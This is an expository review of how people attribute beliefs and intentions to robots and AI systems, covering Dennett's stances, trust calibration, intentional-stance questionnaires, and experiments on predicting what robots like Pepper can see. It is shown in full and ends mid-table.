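# People's theories of machine minds: whether expectations and machine behaviour can be aligned to reduce conflict

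## What it means to have a model of a machine

People have to predict the behaviour of the robots and software they live and work with, and they often do this in the terms they use for other people. Someone might say that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to go to the kitchen, or that a navigation app "thinks" a bridge is open. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers study how people arrive at such descriptions, how well the descriptions predict what the machine does, and what happens when those predictions are wrong.

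When a person cannot predict what a machine will do, the result is often no worse than a pause. Suppose a worker and a robot arm share a bench with a tray of screws on each side. The arm swings towards the middle, and the worker waits because she cannot tell which tray it is heading for. The arm is moving exactly as programmed, but she loses two seconds because she has no usable expectation of it. A confident but wrong expectation would be worse, since she would reach straight into its path. Engineers can give the arm legible motion, which lets an onlooker recognise its goal early, or they can tell the worker how the arm selects its trays. Whether either helps depends on why the person and the machine are in conflict, and ignorance of the machine is only one possible reason.

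### Theory of mind and mental models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. They set aside whether the chimpanzee's inferences are accurate. The difference between making inferences and making accurate ones also matters with machines, because a person can fluently apply a theory of mind to a robot and still be wrong about the robot.

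A person's mental model of a machine is a working picture of what that particular machine knows, wants and can do. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) found few explicit definitions of the term in the literature and proposed one based on use. People use a mental model to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Rouse and Morris admitted that this comes close to a new label for "knowledge". They also cited the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who described people's understanding of systems as messy and incomplete.

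Messy models can still be good enough to act on. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a robot vacuum whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. Its owner expects it to go to the docking station there, remembers that she left a bin in front of the station, and moves the bin. In her model, the vacuum has a goal (recharging) and information about where the station is, but no information about the bin. If the vacuum had turned towards the kitchen only because of its cleaning schedule, she would have moved the bin unnecessarily.

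### Predicting a chess program in three ways

The standard account of how people can predict a machine's behaviour comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to work out its next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the computer's reply from the laws of nature and the actual state of the hardware, tracing the electrical effects of her typed move through the circuits. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice because there are too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the computer will not answer because it isn't plugged in.

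From the design stance, she ignores the circuits and relies on what the parts are for. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to work out the computer's next move. Her prediction holds as long as the machine works as designed. If a component burns out, her prediction will be wrong, and she could have foreseen that only from the physical stance.

From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational agent. She assumes that it has goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and that it has information about the position on the board and perhaps about her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. She then works out the most rational move given those goals and that information, and expects the computer to make it.

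The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the machine but the strongest assumption about it, that its design is optimal as well as working. Predictions of a chess program's moves can fail because its endgame is flawed, the opponent has misjudged its goals, or the position has no single best move. The opponent may also be too weak a player to find the move the program will find. This last limit now applies to everyone, because chess programs outplay all humans. A grandmaster can be nearly certain that a program will win without knowing its next move. Dennett defended the stance on practical grounds. Even in 1971, the best programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and treating them as rational opponents worked often enough to be useful. The same person can also switch between stances, taking the intentional stance when she plays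 the machine, the design stance when she reprograms it and the physical stance when she repairs it.

Dennett also noticed that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the other knew or how it weighed its goals, and question its rationality only later. An owner whose vacuum hits the same chair leg five times will suppose that it cannot see the leg. The owner may be right, but almost any behaviour looks rational under some choice of beliefs and goals, so people who make such revisions can keep a wrong model for a long time.

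The intentional stance is easily confused with anthropomorphism, but it is narrower. In *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, Schellen and Wykowska (2019) use anthropomorphism to mean attributing human traits of many kinds, and the intentional stance to mean explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of mental states. Researchers have tried to measure the intentional stance with questionnaires and other tools. Someone who expects a robot vacuum to look for its docking station is taking the intentional stance, while feeling sorry for it when it gets stuck under the sofa is another kind of anthropomorphism, which doesn't help predict its behaviour.

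### Whether the machine has to have a mind

The chess player can predict the computer's move without thinking that it really believes anything or settling whether it is conscious. Dennett argued that she will arrive at the same prediction whether she speaks of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives this idea a vocabulary for language models, the systems behind chatbots. He treats them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief when its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that one school of philosophy uses the same condition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers uses it only to define a new word. Someone can therefore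 say that a chatbot quasi-believes that animal welfare is important, and predict its answers accordingly, while leaving open whether it believes anything.

Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, raises a serious objection to the claim that people can attribute mental states to a robot without committing to a view on whether those states are real. He asks what makes it true that John attributed to a robot the belief that an object is a toy horse. It cannot be that John said so, because people can attribute beliefs silently. Datteri argues that there is no sharp line between attributing a mental state and holding beliefs about whether it is real. People may think robot minds are real, deny that they are, treat them as part of a story, or have no view. He allows that someone may postulate beliefs in order to predict the robot's behaviour,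 much as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument.

Dennett's chess player is such a person, so the objection does not refute his logical point that prediction does not require belief in a machine mind. But it is a reason not to assume that ordinary people are always so detached. Whether their views about the reality of robot minds change their predictions is an empirical question, and Datteri quotes two researchers in the field, Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who knew of no evidence that these views do.

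Predicting what a machine will do from its beliefs and desires also requires assuming that it will act sensibly on them. Datteri gives the example of a pedestrian at a crossing as an autonomous car approaches. She may credit the car with a desire not to hurt her and still step back, because she thinks a machine might act irrationally. Another pedestrian with the same view of the car's desires walks on. One can also predict a thermostat well by saying that it has the goal of keeping a room warm, without crediting it with any desire. Dennett declined to define rationality, which leaves the intentional stance too vague for exact predictions unless someone fills in the details. Finding out what a person expects of a robot therefore requires asking what she thinks it will do, as well as which mental words she uses for it.

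### Three kinds of human-machine conflict

A human-machine conflict exists when a person and a machine pull towards incompatible actions. In shared control, for example, a person and an automatic controller act on the same steering wheel, joystick or robot at the same time, and their inputs can oppose each other. *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) measures the opposition in direction as ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The value is 0 when both push the same way, ½ at right angles and 1 in opposite directions. A second measure divides the difference between the inputs' strengths by their sum, so a push of 3 units against a push of 1 gives ½.

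A wrong mental model can produce such a struggle between parties who want the same thing. Suppose a driver moves left within her lane to give a cyclist room. Her car's lane-keeping system tracks only the lane markings, but she assumes it has taken the cyclist into account. When it steers her back towards the middle, she takes this for a fault and wrenches the wheel. Had she known what the system responds to, she could have switched it off or signalled first. Varga and colleagues count mismatched internal models among the causes of conflict even where the high-level aims agree. They also show that knowing the other party's target does not always prevent conflict. In their worked example, the human and the automation steer towards points a short distance apart, and the automation receives the human's target as an input. The two keep pushing against each other unless the automation shifts its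 own target.

Other conflicts involve no force, only a disagreement over a decision. Suppose a navigation app recommends a detour. The driver, who wrongly believes that the app has no data on current road closures, ignores it and arrives at a closed bridge. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) distinguishes five places where a conflict can start: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action. The driver's conflict with the app started in information gathering, because the app had information about the closure that she lacked.

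According to Itoh and colleagues, a conflict is a nuisance and worsens performance when the human is right, but is useful when the machine is right, because it may warn the person or stop a mistake. Fewer conflicts are therefore not always better. A more accurate mental model may even increase disagreement. For example, a driver who learns that her app's road-closure data is a day old will rightly reject its advice more often.

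Correcting mental models does not remove a conflict between opposed interests. A chess player knows that the program she is playing is designed to beat her. If she also understood how it evaluated every position, and it had an equally good model of her, both would play better but remain just as opposed, because only one of them can win.

### Changing the machine or changing the person's model

When the trouble comes from a wrong model, there are two ways to close the gap. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, have defined both precisely. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2024 book on the subject, describes the robot's planning problem as a set of facts about the world, the robot's available actions and their costs, its starting state and its goal. The person has her own version of this problem, and may be wrong about the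 actions, their costs, the starting state or the goal. She derives the plans she expects from her version.

Suppose a hospital robot usually brings medicines down a short corridor. Today the floor there is wet and the robot would have to move slowly, so the short route would take 90 seconds and a longer one takes 60. A nurse who doesn't know about the wet floor sees the robot set off in what looks like the wrong direction.

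The robot can change its behaviour and produce an explicable plan, one close to what she expects. In the simplest formulation it picks the plan with the lowest value of

cost + w × distance from the expected plan,

where w sets how much meeting expectations is worth. If the short route has distance 0 and the long route distance 1, the robot takes the short route whenever w is above 30, and each such trip wastes half a minute. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) describes this price in general terms: the robot gives up optimality in its own model in order to be comprehensible.

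Alternatively, the robot can keep its plan and change the nurse's model by telling her that the floor is wet, which is called model reconciliation. According to *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), the explanation only has to bring her to an intermediate model, short of the robot's full one, in which the robot's plan is as good as the best one she can think of.

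The explanation corrects the nurse's belief about the corridor, whereas the explicable plan leaves her believing that the floor is dry, and she may walk down the corridor herself. But explanations take time and attention, which she may not have if she is in a hurry. Both methods also require the robot to have an estimate of her mental model, which is hard to get. Rouse and Morris warned that a hypothetical mental model can reproduce a person's performance fairly well without being the one she actually has.

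### Trust, and why more of it can be worse

A person who cannot check everything a machine does has to decide how far to depend on it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The paper is about people in organisations, and it distinguishes trust from predictability. An employee who knows that her boss punishes whoever brings bad news can predict him perfectly, and for that reason will not risk telling him anything. A machine built to serve somebody else's interests can be just as predictable and deserve as little trust.

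*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, applies the concept of trust to machines. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because workload or lack of time may stop an operator from using a system that she trusts. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, while overtrust exceeds that level and distrust falls below it. As examples of overtrust, the paper cites pilots who failed to take over from their autopilot as it crashed an Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust led some paper mill operators to reject automated controllers and lose their benefits. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the same two errors in automated driving, where a distrustful driver keeps hold of the wheel although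 the car would have driven more safely, and an overtrusting driver endangers herself and others.

An advertising campaign that raised everyone's trust would have helped in the paper mills but made the accidents more likely, which is why Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust should also match what the machine can do in each situation. Suppose a driving system is excellent on a dry motorway and poor in snow. A driver who trusts it moderately in both conditions may have the right level of trust on average, but she is too cautious on the motorway and too relaxed in the snow. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what the machine can do make only a small difference to how far the person trusts it. To do better, she needs a mental model that includes how snow affects the system's performance. Lee and See suggest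 that designers may sometimes do well to choose simpler, less capable automation if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

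## How people attribute beliefs and intentions to robots and software

A driver doesn't get a full description of how snow affects her car's driving system, so she has to build a mental model from what she has seen the car do, how it looks and sounds, and what she knows about other things that move and react, above all people. A machine doesn't have to resemble a person very closely for her to draw on her knowledge of people.

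### Movement, conversation and the observer's own needs

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door in it. Nearly everyone described a story about characters, such as a large triangle bullying the other two shapes. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the viewers must have relied on their movement. They started and turned without anything pushing them, and they seemed to respond to one another.

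Real machines without faces can have the same effect. In a 2007 experiment that Datteri describes, Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances to people who had encountered a motorised wheelchair, and let them choose one. People preferred the intentional stance when the chair reacted to events, and less so when it only repeated a periodic movement. This evidence is rough because, as Schellen and Wykowska point out, the method relies on introspection and on understanding Dennett's terms.

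Conversation also prompts people to treat machines as if they had minds. From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues studied this under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. Yet people in these studies typically denied that they would be polite to a computer.

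Cues from the machine cannot explain why two people who watch the same robot disagree about it. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism that also takes the observer into account, through three factors. The first is that people know what it is like to be human and have no such knowledge of anything else, so they first think of a machine in human terms, especially if it has a face or a voice. The second is that people need to predict and control their surroundings, some more than others, and the third is that they need company. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, give loneliness and a lack of bonds with other people as examples of circumstances that make anthropomorphism more likely.

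If people attribute intentions to a machine in order to make sense of it and predict its behaviour, they will do so most when they understand it least and are least able to notice a mistake.

### Agency and experience

People who attribute a mind to a machine rarely attribute every mental capacity to it. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare pairs of characters, among them a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain or making plans. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences between the characters, which the psychologists called agency (planning and self-control) and experience (feeling and emotion). People credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and God with the reverse. They credited the robot with moderate agency and almost no experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) gives a similar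 summary of research on how people see AI systems.

To predict what a machine will do next, people mostly need a view of its agency. Their views about its experience matter more for how they think they should treat it, and perhaps for how they take its apologies.

Other psychologists divide the mind into three parts. Kara Weisman and colleagues mostly split up experience, distinguishing body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as pride and guilt) and mind (such as remembering and having goals). Researchers have used their questionnaire in robot studies, for example in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*. Kozak and colleagues instead split up agency. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) lists their three parts as emotion, intention and higher-order cognition, such as thought and memory.

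The disagreement comes partly from method. Gray, Gray and Wegner looked for what distinguishes very different characters, while Weisman and colleagues looked for capacities that go together when people judge a single thing, such as a robot or a beetle. Someone may think that a beetle gets hungry but never embarrassed, and an analysis that also covers a baby and God can easily miss that difference. The dispute matters less for predicting machines, because all three schemes include goals, but none of them captures which goals a person attributes to a machine. Someone who gives a robot a high agency score thinks it can plan, but the score doesn't record what she thinks it is planning.

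There is also no standard way to measure these attributions. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires about the mental states people attribute to humanoid robots, and included only 11 in their review. Even in these questionnaires, the attribution of mental states was usually one factor among others.

### Two captions for one robot

Marchesi and colleagues designed a questionnaire, InStance, to find out whether people take the intentional stance. Each of its 34 scenes has three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub, with two captions below them and a slider between the captions. In one scene, iCub is playing cards with a man. When he looks away, iCub leans towards his cards and then returns to its original position. According to one caption, iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his cards; according to the other, it briefly lost its balance.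 Participants move the slider towards the caption they find more plausible. The slider starts at 50 and runs from 0 at the mechanical caption to 100 at the mental one, and a participant's score is the average over all the scenes.

Writing a caption about a robot without implying that it has a mind is surprisingly hard. Before their study, Marchesi and colleagues had 14 philosophy graduates rate the captions from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The raters didn't see the pictures, and "Agent A" replaced the robot's name. The mental captions averaged 8.2, as intended, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the caption pairs.

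The 106 Italian speakers who took the final version had an average score of 40.7, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues showed that this is significantly above 0 and concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance. The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak because the slider does not go below 0. A few clearly mental choices from each participant would have been enough to produce a significant result.

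The averages for single scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Nine scenes averaged above 50, and eight of these showed a person with the robot. Participants also disagreed sharply about many scenes. One scene had an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 42, close to the maximum of about 50, so most participants must have moved the slider far towards one end or the other. But participants' overall scores followed a normal distribution rather than splitting into two groups, which suggests that the same person often chose the mental caption for one scene and the mechanical caption for another. This fits Dennett's idea that people switch stances according to what works.

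Experience with robots made no detectable difference, though only 17 participants had any. It is also unclear whether a score of 40.7 is high or low, because there is no score for humans to compare it with. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a person in the photographs, but participants found it very strange, since people don't normally explain human behaviour in mechanical terms such as motor calibration.

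Spatola and colleagues gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best statistically, which became the Intentional Stance Test-2. These scenes formed two groups, with an average score of 51 when iCub interacted with people and 31 when it acted alone. A second sample of 135 people produced almost the same gap, 49 against 28. Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complex than solitary actions, and that people simplify them by thinking in terms of intentions. The captions may also contribute to the gap. Cheating at cards makes a better story than losing one's balance, and the researchers worry that cheating brings in a moral judgement.

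Spatola and colleagues also used the test to check the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. The theory predicts that people who dislike ambiguity and unpredictability will attribute intentions more readily. They did, but only slightly. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25, and even 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues predicted that people who enjoy hard thinking would attribute fewer intentions, because they would make the effort to find a mechanical explanation. But these people attributed slightly more. In the discussion, the researchers say the theory predicts this result, because people who like to think also want to feel in control. If the theory can accommodate both results, neither is much evidence for it.

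Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle asked people to judge the same behaviours performed by either a robot or a human. Schellen and Wykowska report that people found the robots' behaviours about as intentional as the humans'. When de Graaf and Malle later asked for explanations, people explained robot and human actions with the same kinds of reasons, including beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates.

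Marchesi and colleagues describe a similar experiment with pictures and short descriptions, such as "Ellis burns the cake", where Ellis was either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants again gave similar explanations for both, but were less confident about the robot. In all these studies, people considered a description at leisure, and they might react differently to a robot in the same room.

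People also use beliefs and intentions to explain the behaviour of robots that don't look human. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations people expect robots to give into categories such as belief, desire, perception and choice. One participant wrote that a robot with little resemblance to a human had hung up the wet washing to save money instead of using the tumble dryer.

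### When answers and reactions disagree

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies. They found that people are least inclined to attribute mental states to computers, more inclined to attribute them to robots, and most to humans. Socially interactive behaviour seems to affect this pattern. Attribution also depends on the person's age and motivation and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. The studies' results sometimes conflicted because some relied on what people reported and others on their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity.

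Nass's computer users showed such a conflict when they were polite to computers but denied it. Brain scans can instead suggest that people are not attributing a mind to a machine. Datteri describes an experiment in which Chaminade and colleagues (2012) told participants that they were playing rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot with artificial intelligence, or a random number generator. The researchers also said that the robot had a strategy for winning. Two brain areas that people use when thinking about other minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded only to the human, even though an opponent with a strategy seems a strong candidate for the intentional stance.

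People's responses to a robot also depend on what they believe controls it. Schellen and Wykowska cite a study in which brain regions for thinking about minds were more active when participants believed that a person was controlling a robotic avatar than when they believed that the same avatar's actions were pre-programmed. Wiese and colleagues (2012) showed participants a robot face that looked left or right while they had to tell apart objects appearing on either side of it. The robot's gaze directed their attention more strongly when the experimenters had told them that a human controlled the robot.

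In these experiments, the researchers told participants something about the robot and assumed they believed it. Datteri objects that the researchers never made sure the instruction had changed the participants' mental models.

People's behaviour in more natural settings can be just as ambiguous. In a study that Schellen and Wykowska discuss, mobile rubbish bins moved towards litter and made twisting and bowing movements, and children often put the litter in them. The researchers inferred that the children had attributed an intention to the bins. They may have, but a child who saw a bin stop next to litter could also know what to do without attributing a mind to it.

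The self-reports and the brain scans may be consistent. A person can work out that a robot "wants" the ball without having the fast, partly automatic reactions she has to another human. Both the reasoning and the reactions could matter in practice, since a worker may correctly identify a robot arm's goal and still fail to follow its "gaze" as she would a colleague's.

### Useful talk, real belief and rationality

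Datteri argues that attributing a mental state is hard to separate from believing in it, which creates a problem for questionnaires such as InStance. Someone who picks the cheating caption may believe that iCub wanted to cheat, or may just find the caption a convenient summary of the scene. Someone else may prefer that caption but choose the other one for fear that the experimenter will think her naive. InStance responses therefore cannot be used to distinguish a convenient description from a real belief. Datteri concedes that this is a problem only for studies in which the distinction matters, and he thinks such studies are rare.

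In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked people directly what they really believe about robots' minds. In a pilot study, 66 Swedish speakers chose between three positions on whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions. They were then asked whether robots, including future ones, can have them in principle.

| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
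|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| They lack them, or cannot have them | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |

The participants then considered 15 statements about thinking, for example that it requires a nervous system, and answered the second question again. Only 6 of the 66 changed their position, so these views seem fairly stable, though the exercise was short and the researchers used a small convenience sample of mostly young people.

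Only three people in this study thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. Among the InStance participants with no experience of robots, 30% leaned towards the mental captions overall. The gap is only suggestive, because the two groups answered different questions in different countries, but it would fit with many people describing robots in mental terms without believing the descriptions. Researchers who only allow yes or no answers also miss how many people are agnostic.

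Datteri's point that people may not expect a machine to act sensibly on its beliefs matters more for predicting what machines will do. None of the questionnaires he discusses tests for this expectation. Suppose two people both think that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most sensible, while the second has learned a rule that a vacuum with a low battery turns towards the room with the docking station. If someone has shut the kitchen door, the first person might expect the vacuum to look for another way in, and the second might expect it to bump into the door. These two people could choose the same captions throughout the InStance questionnaire and still make different predictions.

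The second person's model is both mental and mechanical, which the slider does not allow for. Datteri finds the same problem in the captions. In one scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. The mechanical caption describes iCub as tracking her hand movements. But to track a hand, a robot needs some internal representation of where the hand is, and attributing that representation to it is already close to attributing a mental state.

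There is some evidence that people think in this mixed way. Larghi and Datteri (2024), in *Mentalistic stances towards robots*, studied explanations of robot behaviour they collected in a project with children. They describe a style of explanation that divides the robot into modules that process representations. They call this style "folk cognitivist" and argue that it differs from Dennett's design stance.

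Datteri suggests borrowing from research on infants to test whether people expect rationality. In 1995, Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path to its destination. One group saw the ball go around an obstacle in its way, while the other saw it take the same detour needlessly, with the obstacle behind it. Then the researchers removed the obstacle. Infants from the first group were more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, even though they had already seen the curved path. They apparently expected the ball to reach its goal by the shortest available route.

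To test whether people expect robots to act rationally, researchers could show them a delivery robot driving around a box, then ask which way it will go once the box is gone. This test defines rationality narrowly, as taking the shortest unobstructed route, but it would record an actual prediction.

### Minds attributed to chatbots

A chatbot has no body to move, so its language is what leads people to attribute a mind to it. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements back into questions, began to credit it with understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this "ELIZA effect" as evidence that such attributions can come from the observer's habits of interpretation and need not reflect what the system can do. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people learned to assume fluent language has a mind behind it because, for most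 of history, almost everything that produced open-ended, meaningful language was a person.

Researchers disagree about whether the ELIZA effect also explains why people attribute minds to today's language models. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that sustained, seemingly intentional dialogue sets these models apart from ELIZA, which relied on superficial cues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that better performance might just strengthen the effect. Both could be right, because the effect concerns why people attribute a mind, and the same habit can lead to useful predictions about one system and bad ones about another. A user who thought ELIZA understood her would have expected it to notice when she contradicted herself, which it could not do. The same expectation of a modern chatbot will often be correct.

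Surveys give very different figures for how many people see a mind in AI:

- About two-thirds of respondents thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, according to ISPR's *Most users think ChatGPT is conscious, survey finds* (2024).
- One in five US adults believed in 2023 that some AI systems were already sentient, as Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) found in a nationally representative survey.
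- Fewer than one in twenty of the Swedish speakers in the 2026 pilot thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Respondents can attribute "some degree" of consciousness to a system if they see even the faintest trace, while calling it sentient is a firmer commitment. The Swedish question asked about robots, which may have made people think of vacuum cleaners and factory arms. It also asked about agency, whereas the two American questions asked about experience. This makes the order of the results odd, because earlier research found that people see moderate agency and little experience in AI, so more of them should credit it with intentions than with feelings.

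One possible reason is that chatbots have changed how people attribute minds to machines. *LLMorphism* cites three studies from 2024 to 2026 in which users attributed mental states to language models, including capacities associated with experience. A program that writes fluently about sadness gives people a cue for experience that a robot arm does not. However, comparing surveys with different questions and samples cannot establish such a change. The US public also expects sentient AI within two to five years, according to the Sentience Institute, which runs the American survey.

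The distinction between agency and experience also affects how people respond to AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, treat an AI's autonomy and its sentience as separate parts of a person's mental model that affect how threatening people find it and how much moral consideration they give it. Two users may both say that a chatbot "has a mind" when one thinks it can suffer and the other thinks it can pursue its own plans, so only the second has a reason to watch what it does with her files.

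### One behaviour in three vocabularies

Language can also change how people see a robot that does not look human. In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a platform for testing this. A small simulated robot drives around a bookshop or a house, and a language model describes its actions in one of three vocabularies. When a user sends the robot to the wellness shelf, the mentalistic description is that it believes it knows the way, the goal-based description is that it is moving to reach the shelf, and the mechanical description covers the system's low-level operations.

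Pisaneschi and colleagues propose showing people a video in which the robot's behaviour stays the same and only the commentary changes, so that any difference in what people attribute to the robot must come from the words. People would also see the video without commentary, for comparison. They want to know which vocabulary helps people predict the robot, and which makes people trust it more without understanding it better. A robot that talks about its beliefs could easily cause overtrust.

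The platform's sample dialogues show how hard it is to change only the vocabulary. When the user asks for its position, the mentalistic robot gives its coordinates and says it is 95% confident in them. The goal-based robot gives its coordinates and the direction it is facing, but no confidence level. If people predicted the first robot better, the confidence figure might be the reason. The robot's behaviour could also change with the vocabulary, because the language model that selects its actions takes the vocabulary as an input. A clean experiment would therefore need to describe the same recorded run in all three vocabularies, with the same facts in each.

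## How well people predict what robots and AI systems will do

To find out whether attributing beliefs to a robot helps people predict its behaviour, researchers have to compare the predictions with what the robot does. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, found that researchers had rarely made this comparison. There was plenty of evidence that people take the intentional stance towards robots, but its predictive power was "largely unassessed".

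One recommended test is the false-belief task from developmental psychology. A participant sees an agent watch a ball go into one of two baskets. While the agent is away, someone moves the ball to the other basket, and the participant has to predict where the agent will look for it. The agent's belief has to be false because, if it were true, the participant could predict correctly from the ball's position without considering what the agent believes.

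Adults can easily judge what other people know about their surroundings because they know roughly what other people can see and hear, but robots are harder to judge. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke imagine someone on a busy street with three robots: one that detects objects behind walls, one that cannot see through glass and one that sees as humans do. To predict all three, she would have to track three different sets of beliefs about the same street. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and adjust from there. They add that people who misjudge what a robot knows about its surroundings will also struggle to talk to it about the objects there.

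### Guessing what a robot can see

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, ran the false-belief task with 155 participants and videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of Pepper and silently moved the ball to the other basket. Pepper then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants looked at before it moved, assuming that people look where they expect something to happen.

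When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 participants who looked at an arm in time expected Pepper to point to the original basket. They assumed it could not see through the curtain any better than they could. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected it to point to the original basket, as if it had not seen the ball move. Participants seem to have been unsure whether a robot can see through clear plastic, although Thellman and Ziemke admit they had too little data to detect anything but a large effect.

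In another version, the baskets made noises that would have told a human behind the curtain where the ball was. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people expected Pepper to understand the noises. But they write that all eight recorded glances went to the arm on the side of the original basket, which by their own account means the opposite. The result is unusable until someone resolves this contradiction.

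These experiments show only what people assume, since the Pepper in the videos could not see. To find out whether people can correct a wrong assumption, Thellman and Ziemke showed them a robot with unusual eyesight. It always pointed to the right basket behind the opaque curtain and the wrong one behind the transparent curtain. At first, only 26% of predictions were correct, because the robot's behaviour was chosen to contradict what most participants expected. After they had seen it respond once, 64% were correct, and in the next three rounds 73%, 75% and 69%.

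People can therefore learn to predict an unfamiliar robot quickly, but they may not have learned what it sees. When the transparent curtain was closed, the robot always pointed to the empty basket. A participant who noticed this could predict the robot perfectly without any belief about what it could see, but would predict incorrectly as soon as the experimenter left the curtain open.

Thellman and Ziemke also tried telling people in advance what the robot could and could not perceive. People who had this information predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for a group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that such information might not help much. But 74 predictions are weak evidence for that conclusion. An improvement of 19 percentage points would be valuable if it were real, and the information did help significantly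 for the robot that could see through the opaque curtain.

### Showing people the robot's field of view

A robot with an ordinary camera may see much less than people expect. Humans have a horizontal field of view of more than 180 degrees, while the camera on the robot Pepper covers 54.4 degrees. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a person asked a busy robot to pass a cup that was outside its view. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over. If such a robot first turns the wrong way to look for the cup, the person wonders what it is doing.

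Wang and colleagues tested whether people predict better when they can see the limits of a robot's view. Their 41 participants assembled a model aeroplane from parts on a table in front of the robot, Pepper. For each part, they decided whether Pepper could see it, and either asked for it if they thought so or said they would get it themselves. They wore a headset that added virtual objects to the scene, and made one decision with each display they saw.

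| What the headset added | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s |

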